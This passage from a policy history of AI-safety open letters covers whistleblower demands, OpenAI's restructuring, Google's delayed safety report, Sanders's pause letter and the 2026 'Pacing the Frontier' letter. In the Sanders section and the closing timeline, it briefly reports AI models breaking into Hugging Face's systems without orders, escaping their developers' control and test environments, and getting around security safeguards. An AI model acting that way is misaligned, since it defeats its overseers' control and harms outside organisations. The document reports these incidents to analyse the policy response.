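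The letter cannot have caused OpenAI's concession, which came twelve days earlier. Kwon's account would mean that the company had spotted the problem before the press did, but it did not change its policy until six days after Vox's first report, when its own staff were also asking questions. Press exposure is therefore the best explanation. Kokotajlo and other insiders contributed to that exposure through what they did before the letter.

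The concession may have made the letter easier to publish, since former employees could now criticise OpenAI by name at less risk to their equity. The signatories still had reason to make the demand, because they were addressing every advanced AI company and OpenAI's release did not cover everyone.

The scandal at OpenAI explains the timing of Anthropic's changes to its severance agreements better than the letter does. In July 2024 one of Anthropic's co-founders, replying to a public accusation on an internet forum, acknowledged that some of these agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He promised not to enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns, and wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June, three days before the letter.

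### The companies' reply

When the letter appeared, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. The Decoder noted that the company already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee. These were real channels, but the signatories had asked for one outside the company. OpenAI would decide what happened to a report made to its own hotline. Altman also sat on the new committee, so an employee who took a complaint about his decisions there would have been complaining partly to him. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board.

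Companies also argue that confidentiality protects trade secrets. That is a good reason to stop employees from publishing a model's design, as the signatories accepted, but not to ban criticism. A former employee who says that OpenAI releases products too quickly gives competitors nothing they can copy, yet a non-disparagement agreement would forbid the statement.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to the demand that employees be allowed to publish confidential information. The signatories wanted to allow this wherever no "adequate" process existed, but did not say who would judge adequacy. An employee might misjudge a danger, or publish details of a security flaw that an attacker could use before the company fixed it. Sending the information to a regulator avoids most of that harm, but in June 2024 few regulators were equipped to receive it.

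The confidentiality rules also made the letter less persuasive. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed. In the accompanying newspaper interview, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories' agreements may explain why they revealed so little. But the public could not tell whether they knew of something serious that they could not discuss or had only general worries. An official allowed to receive confidential evidence could tell the difference.

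### What companies have done since

OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024, four months after the letter. The letter may have contributed, but by then OpenAI was also facing an official complaint and questions from a senator about its contracts. According to a safety index that the Future of Life Institute released in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. That the other six had not done so a year after the letter suggests that it put little pressure on them.

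Anthropic set up an anonymous way for staff to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It had promised such a process in 2023, so the letter did not cause it. Companies' reporting channels generally lead to managers or directors, and do not usually include the independent organisation that the signatories wanted.

It is much harder to judge whether companies have become more open to criticism. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot establish which account is right. Employees deciding whether to speak up face the same uncertainty,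 which may be enough to keep them quiet.

No leading company appears to have accepted the letter's demand about publishing confidential information. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still bind former employees across the industry, even at companies that have given up the right to stop them from criticising the company.

### California and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with their directors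 every quarter. These requirements put into law much of the letter's demand for an anonymous route to the board.

But the protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a programmer who discovered a danger by chance might not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues also criticise the definition of catastrophe, which requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected a failure to injure 40 people and cause $500 million in damage would be protected only if the company had broken the law. SB 53 does not protect people who go to the press.

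Some signatories took part in the debate that led to this law. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and Saunders publicly supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill with whistleblower protections, which Newsom vetoed the next month. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, had introduced SB 1047 in February, four months before the letter. The signatories probably strengthened the case for protecting whistleblowers in a legislative effort already under way.

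In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened a channel through which insiders can report suspected breaches anonymously. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the act from retaliation. Insiders still have to report a breach of the law, but this matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can be a breach. The letter did not lead to this protection, since the EU's legislators had approved the relevant article of the act before June 2024.

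### The federal bill

The letter's influence is easiest to document in the US Congress. Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. That year Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's agreements. On 15 May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with five co-sponsors from both parties.

The bill would fill the gap the signatories described. It covers failures to respond to substantial dangers as well as violations of law, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that employees would need only a reasonable belief in what they report. Employees who suffer retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court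 to get their jobs back, with double back pay and compensation. No employment agreement could waive these rights, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains.

Supporters of the bill have cited the letter as evidence. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, notes that over a dozen AI employees said in June 2024 that confidentiality agreements and fear had stopped them raising concerns. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, called the people who published the letter "the heart and soul of accountability". His organisation exists to promote such laws, so his praise is weaker evidence of the letter's influence than the committee's use of it.

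The letter gave legislators named witnesses and a clear account of the legal gap. It was one of several reasons to act, and the evidence here doesn't show that it prompted the bill. The sponsors mainly justified the bill by pointing to the companies' restrictive agreements, which Vox had exposed first. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained about those agreements in 2024 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

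The bill has not become law and was still pending in early November 2026. In June, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. Legal 500 reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's was probably one of them.

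If Congress does not pass the whistleblower bill before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for laws on frontier models. The law firm also warns that divided government makes the outcome uncertain. The bill's support from both parties should help, but it has not been enough to get the bill passed in 2026.

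### Whether narrow demands did better

The right-to-warn letter produced more usable proposals than the extinction statement or the call to prohibit superintelligence. Legislators could turn "provide an anonymous process" into a clause of a law without defining superintelligence. They could also support that clause without believing that AI might cause human extinction, which helps explain why conservative and liberal senators sponsored the same bill.

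A demand that is easy to check can still fail, as the demand for a six-month pause did. How much a demand would hurt the company matters at least as much as how easy it is to check. A company that drops a non-disparagement clause or opens a hotline does not fall behind its competitors, and it may find recruiting easier. Letting employees publish confidential information could hurt it far more, and companies did not accept that demand even though it was quite specific.

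The signatories also had less leverage than the reporters who had covered OpenAI's contracts. Vox could publish company documents that contradicted what OpenAI's executives were saying, while the signatories were still bound by confidentiality.

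## Letters that hold companies to their own promises, 2025 and 2026

The right-to-warn signatories had asked AI companies for new promises, but in 2025 and 2026 other letter-writers quoted promises that companies had already made. These writers did not have to prove that AI is dangerous, only that a company was breaking its promise. The method worked best on OpenAI, which had written its promise into its founding documents.

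### OpenAI's charitable purpose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capping investors' returns and keeping the subsidiary under the control of the nonprofit's board. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable projects but no longer control the company.

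On 17 April 2025 a group of lawyers, AI researchers, charities and former OpenAI employees wrote to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. They asked the two officials to stop the plan. According to NBC DFW, they delivered the letter to OpenAI's board the following Tuesday and published it the next day under the title "Not For Private Gain". Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees, while an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat counted ten former employees.

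Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, as did Margaret Mitchell, who had sharply criticized the 2023 pause letter. These researchers disagreed about which dangers of AI mattered most, but all thought a charity should keep to its purpose.

The legal argument started from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, "benefits all of humanity". Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". OpenAI defended the restructuring as a way to raise the money it needed, but a change that helps OpenAI build AGI could still defeat the company's mission if it removes the nonprofit's power to decide how the technology is used.

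The signatories then compared the duties of directors at a charity and at a public benefit corporation. A charity's directors must put its purpose first, and an attorney general can take them to court if they do not. The directors of a public benefit corporation may balance the public benefit against profit, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they do so. OpenAI's promise would therefore have remained in writing but lost its main enforcer, the attorney general.

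OpenAI planned to compensate the nonprofit with shares. A charity that sells a building can spend the proceeds on its purpose, but the signatories argued that control over the company was itself the nonprofit's means of protecting the public, so "no sale price can compensate for loss of control". Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who helped lead the group, told the Associated Press that he was ultimately worried about who would own and control the technology once it existed.

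### What changed at OpenAI

On 5 May 2025, 18 days after the date of the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

This is good evidence that outside pressure changed OpenAI's plan, but the letter was only part of that pressure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and shows that Jennings began her review more than a year before October 2025, so at least six months before the letter. Other groups had also written to the attorneys general, and Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same plan. The letter did not start the officials' inquiry, but it probably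 strengthened their case and made it harder for them to approve the original plan without explanation. They might have reached the same result without it.

Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2025), sent to the attorneys general later in May, called the new plan possibly "a step in the right direction" and asked for details. OpenAI had revealed so little that the group had to assess what Delaware law would require by default. "Control" could mean that the nonprofit would continue to direct the company, or only that it would have enough votes to choose the company's directors, who could then balance the mission against profit.

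OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in a 13-page letter to Bonta dated 15 May. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, by the journalist who obtained the letter, concluded that the company most feared anything that slowed its fundraising. This gave the attorneys general leverage before they took any formal action. They could still block the plan, and SoftBank, the largest investor in OpenAI's latest funding round, could reduce its investment if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year.

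The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, on conditions that OpenAI had accepted. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

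Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition behind the letter, discussed the outcome on the 80,000 Hours podcast that November. He thought the conditions were much better than the December 2024 plan, since the mission still governed safety decisions and the attorneys general kept a right of oversight. But he thought the public had got a bad deal compared with OpenAI's original structure. The nonprofit had lost its exclusive claim to AGI and its right to profits above the caps on investors' returns, which had been removed. The safety committee had strong formal powers but only four part-time members and no permanent staff.

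Public Citizen, a consumer group that had written to the same officials, was more sceptical. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. If so, the Not For Private Gain group saved a form of control that the nonprofit had already failed to use. The October conditions only partly address this objection. They give the nonprofit clearer powers over safety, but most of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to oversee.

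Even so, these letters came closer to achieving their goal than the pause letter or most of the Google employees' letters, mainly because they were addressed to two attorneys general who could sue OpenAI. The signatories had no power over the company, and most of them could not have sued it themselves for breaking its charitable purpose. The attorneys general needed legal arguments more than signatures, and Altman could not safely complete the restructuring while they objected.

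### Google's late safety report

Google DeepMind had made a much looser promise. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them, "provide public transparency" on how they did so, and explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part. They could withhold information that was commercially sensitive or would increase the risk.

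Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report, and soon offered the model to all users of its free chatbot.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published or said | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental" | 0 |
| 3 April | A product manager said a report would follow once the model was no longer experimental | 9 |
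| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety | 22 |
| 28 April | A longer document with results on dangerous capabilities | 34 |

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google in an open letter of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and TIME reported it first. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when.

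Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then confirmed to TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. The institute could still find problems then, but not in time to warn Google before millions of people were using the model.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads it. The Seoul text does not require companies to publish a report on the day of release, and Google published one within five weeks, so on a literal reading it was late only by the standard its critics had chosen. But the companies had promised transparency so that outsiders could judge a model's risks, and transparency is much less useful if the public is already using the model. The parliamentarians were also right to reject Google's "experimental" label, because it described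 Google's plans for the model and did not affect how many people could use it. Their complaint about outside testers was stronger still, since the April document mentioned external testers without naming any.

Google's later practice was better. In November 2025 it published a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release, even though it called the model a "preview". It also named several outside testers and said the AI Security Institute had received early access. Google does not appear to have published the timetable that the parliamentarians requested.

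The letter may have encouraged this improvement, but Google had other reasons to publish on time. At the end of July it had agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers report on their most capable models to the AI Office around the time of release. California's SB 53 was also about to take effect. It requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outsiders took part. The law set a deadline, which the Seoul text had not done, and Google would have had to meet it even if no British parliamentarian had complained.

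### Senator Sanders's letter to three chief executives

On 10 August 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He was the only signatory, so the letter's force came from his position as a senator rather than from numbers or expertise. He had used similar material in the spring, when he announced a bill to halt data centre construction. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted the 2023 pause letter's call for a government moratorium. It also quoted Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had both said they would favour slowing down if others did too.

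Events that summer strengthened his case. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then found that their own models had also escaped their control. In the week before the letter, researchers announced that they had used AI to create new viruses. Sanders (2026) cited these events and a warning from the companies' own employees, and quoted a promise from each company to stop in dangerous circumstances. "Stand by your words," he wrote. "Pause AI development." He warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the three men did not.

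| Company | Promise that Sanders quoted | Position on 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up | Anthropic had dropped this pledge in February 2026 |
| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk if Meta could not reduce the risk | Meta had revised its framework in April 2026, and had not announced that any model was at this level |
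| OpenAI | 2025: halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until strong safeguards were in place | In force, and OpenAI had just said it could not rule out that its next model was at this level |

Anthropic made its promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, except in extreme emergencies. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. TIME and Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious. The company also committed to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports.

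Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and Kaplan had a point, because if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may build the most advanced models. But Anthropic could have predicted this competition in 2023, when it made the pledge and gained a reputation for caution from it. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

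Sanders dated the pledge to 2023 but did not mention that Anthropic had since withdrawn it, so readers would have assumed that Anthropic was breaking a current policy. He could have made the more accurate and more damaging complaint that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and that less than six months later its models were found to have broken into other organisations' systems.

The Meta quotation has a different weakness. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it set the "critical" threshold at a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model escaping from a test is alarming but doesn't necessarily meet that definition. Sanders wrote that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold", using "critical" in its everyday sense, while Meta and OpenAI use it as a technical term and decide for themselves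 when it applies. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) identified this as the gap Sanders was trying to close.

OpenAI's promise matched events most closely. Three days before the letter, the company had disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and it had slowed the release. On 1 September it formally classified Astra as "critical", and two days later it began releasing it. OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had adequate safeguards, and it said that it now had them, including a public version that refused advanced requests about hacking. Someone who had read only Sanders's quotation might therefore wrongly think that OpenAI had broken its promise. However, OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

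### The replies and the bill

None of the three companies had responded publicly when The Next Web published its article on the day of the letter, and Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg appear not to have replied directly in public since. Eight days after the letter, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training, but linked this to its security problems. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development, and Altman agreed. Neither man presented this as an answer to Sanders, judging by the statements in NDTV's *Pause AI* (2026). Sanders called it "a start, but it's not enough", and compared it to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

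In October Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Sanders publicly asked him whether these included mass unemployment or extinction, according to Common Dreams' *Global Financial Crisis?*. By then the exchange was about Altman's general attitude rather than any promise OpenAI had made.

Sanders carried out his threat to legislate. On 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, repeated the three promises and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies "to their words". It also claimed that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to keep those promises, which was unfair to OpenAI after its pause in August. Sanders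 introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

The bill goes far beyond anything the companies had promised. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause in the House version covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, in effect the threshold at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet on the market, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written its safety rules. Taken literally, this would also stop a company from retraining an existing model to fix a dangerous flaw.

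The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, and people who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Its sponsors therefore had to define the term, which the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement had left vague. Sanders and Casar's summary of the Act includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which some existing models arguably do already. According to The Standard, the House bill defines superintelligence as a system that surpasses people in most fields. Both texts also include systems able to disempower humanity, whatever their general ability.

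Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and wrote that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

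Politicians were more hesitant. In August Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they supported Sanders's call to the companies. None of them embraced it, and about half did not respond. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, answered, "A pause is fine — but then what?" His question is fair, because Sanders did not suggest in the letter what should happen during the pause or when it should end. The bill, unlike the letter, makes the end of the pause depend on new safety rules, but a hostile president could prolong the pause by not staffing the department, or end it early by approving weak rules.

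In early November 2026, the bill was still in committee in both chambers. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) had predicted that such legislation was unlikely to pass in that Congress, but that a Democratic victory in the midterm elections could lead to investigations and subpoenas. After the Democrats won both chambers, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who had helped introduce the House bill, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence on "day 1" of the new Congress.

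Even with their new majorities, the Democrats cannot pass the bill on their own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump has opposed far milder rules, and his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models by executive order. By the beginning of December, Democratic leaders had not even agreed whether to set up a special committee on AI.

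Investigations are much easier, because a committee's majority can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent. Sanders was the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education and labour when he wrote the letter, so he is in line to chair it. He had little power to act on his warning to the three men in August, but he will have more in January. Voters brought about that change, and in an exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of them said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. There is no sign that Sanders's letter was the reason.

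The letter and the bill are clearly linked, because Sanders wrote both and announced one in the other. But the letter may have added little, since he already wanted to halt AI development before August and the security incidents would have given him a reason to introduce the bill anyway. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, so his campaign as a whole did affect the political agenda.

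### Enforcing and rewriting a promise

Quoting a company's promise can prove at most that the company has not kept it, and only if the promise is specific, still in force and possible to check from outside. OpenAI's articles of incorporation met these requirements reasonably well, because anyone could compare them with the company's plan to give up nonprofit control. The Seoul commitments had no deadline, and most of the promises Sanders quoted depended on the companies' own risk assessments.

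A broken promise does not prove that a company's conduct is dangerous. Google's late report, for example, could have described a safe model. A company that never promised anything cannot be accused of hypocrisy, even if it is more reckless than one that did. Sanders could quote three pledges because three companies had written them down. If such letters embarrass only the companies that make promises, companies may make fewer of them.

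A company can most easily escape a promise by rewriting it before anyone can enforce it. Google did this when it removed the ban on weapons work from its AI Principles, and Anthropic did it with its pledge to pause. OpenAI tried to do it through its restructuring, which would have replaced a duty to put the mission first with a duty to balance the mission against profit. Of the three companies, only OpenAI needed public officials not to object, and it alone had to retreat.

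Companies may have good reasons to change a safety policy, since nobody in 2023 could have foreseen exactly what models would be able to do in 2026. A permanent ban on revisions would lock in early mistakes. But each company decides on its own when its promise is outdated, and it is most likely to decide this when keeping the promise starts to cost it money.

California's SB 53 has made it slightly harder for companies to rewrite their safety promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may still weaken it, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, so a critic who finds a breach can now write to an official with legal power, as the Not For Private Gain group did. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried this in February 2026, when it alleged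 that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model.

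## The 2026 letter from employees of the AI companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at competing AI companies, including some of the industry's most senior managers, signed an open letter asking the US government to prepare for a slowdown. They were not yet requesting the slowdown itself. Google's employees, by contrast, had mostly been arguing with their own managers when they wrote to oppose military contracts.

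### The request

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) consists of two short paragraphs of argument and one request. The signatories first said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which would mean AI systems designing and training their successors. Each better system could then do better research and produce a still better one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If each round took less time than the last, people would have less and less time to examine a new system before it helped build the next. The signatories conceded that it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress, but they saw "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

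The signatories argued that the world may therefore need "the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it, and there is not yet a way to slow everyone together. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, between countries as well as companies. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development across companies, including the option to slow it.

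The signatories wanted companies to have a way to check on one another before anyone decided to slow down. The government could have met this request in full while every company went on training at full speed. The 2023 pause letter had asked companies to stop immediately but offered them no such way to check.

The employees did not specify what the tools should be. A technical tool might let inspectors confirm how much computing power a company had used for training without seeing its model's design. A governance tool might be a treaty that settles who inspects and what happens to a country that cheats. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some experts favoured a deal like nuclear arms agreements, with verification and limits on both sides. Groups of scientists made more detailed proposals that autumn.

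The signatories wanted the effort to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". By Nolan's account, the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting such releases. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But controls on releases do not address the danger that the signatories described, because a company can use an unreleased model internally to build its successor.

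### How the press reported it

Many readers will have gathered from the headlines that AI workers wanted a slowdown. Gold's CNN story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, began by wrongly reporting that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development, although its next paragraph quoted the actual request. The Next Web's headline more accurately described the signatories as asking for "a way to slow AI down", and its reporter explained in the article that the letter was not a call to stop. Nolan also wrote that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause".

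The wording that confused journalists helped the organisers recruit signatories. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that strongly supports the request, praises the organisers for separating preparation for a slowdown from the slowdown itself, for writing "pacing" rather than "pause", and for not spelling out the threat to human survival. People could sign whether they thought a slowdown was premature or overdue. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing AI development would ever be necessary, but thought having no plan was negligent. His colleague Leo Gao described a "deadly race" and wanted companies to coordinate to slow it down. The commentary also predicts that opponents will ignore the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down.

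### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatories late on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). An early version of the letter's website showed 1,171, and the count had reached 1,224 by the next day.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter with several of his co-founders, including Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. He was the only head of a leading AI company among the signatories that the organisers and reporters highlighted. Others who signed were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI.

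Unlike nearly all the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, several of the 2026 signatories direct the training of frontier models. They could have promised to slow their own work, as the biologists of 1974 had done, but they did not, and they did not threaten to stop working. Their influence over the government came mainly from their knowledge of the technology.

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company had signed by the evening of 28 July, and thezvi reproduced his figures.

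| Company | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn's counts miss employees without a profile and include people who have left but not updated theirs. The Google figure is the least reliable. Google's parent company has almost 200,000 employees, so 10,219 can cover only part of it, presumably DeepMind, but some signatories who listed Google as their employer may work elsewhere in the company. Trask counted signatories by searching the website for company names, which also appear beside signatories' comments, so he may have counted some people twice.

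Anthropic's share is nearly three times OpenAI's, so most of these errors would not change its lead. The order of OpenAI and Google is less certain. The figures also include sales staff and recruiters, who were probably less likely to sign than researchers, so they may understate support among the people who build the models.

Signing carried little risk at Anthropic because the chief executive had signed too, and some staff may have found it awkward not to sign. An Anthropic employee's signature is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than one from a Google employee, whose company had taken no position.

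### Schulman's reason for signing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The first section describes this kind of influence, which here worked across competing companies. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could now see that hundreds of people at the other company shared their worry about automated research. Managers at each company also learned that their competitors' chief scientists would support work on slowing down together.

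The July letter went further than the February letter on military contracts, because some of its signatories were managers with a say in what their companies do. But while its signatories agreed that the means of slowing down should exist, the letter left unclear whether any company would stop if the others did. A company facing the prisoner's dilemma needs to know that most. Schulman seems to have seen this gap, since he also wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

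### How the companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Like the OpenAI promise quoted in the 2023 pause letter, this statement gave no date.

Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to research on recursive self-improvement that it had published a month earlier, in June. According to Nolan, the company had already argued in that research that the world lacked the tools to pace the acceleration deliberately.

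Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN. Neither appears to have endorsed the letter as a company, although senior people at both had signed. thezvi considered Elon Musk's xAI the most conspicuous absence from the signatories. But according to Gold, Musk and Sam Altman had recently backed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an international body to set standards for new models.

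### What happened next

The table lists the main events around the letter and the reasons that the people responsible gave for them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face | None, as nobody had ordered it |
| 28 July | *Employees published Pacing the Frontier* | AI research may soon be automated |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a pause in some frontier training | A model had escaped from its test environment |
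| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, said he was leaving Anthropic | The companies were "gambling with our lives" |
| 12 September | Amodei called for slower progress and promised to admit embedded evaluators | Faster progress and the Hugging Face breach |
| Mid-September | President Trump rejected a slowdown | "Whoever wins AI wins" |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A model had got around security safeguards |
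| Late September | The United States and China announced an AI incident hotline and further talks | Cooperation on AI safety |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord | Building trust in the technology |
| 15 October | Anthropic announced that evaluators had employee-level access | Its promise of 12 September |
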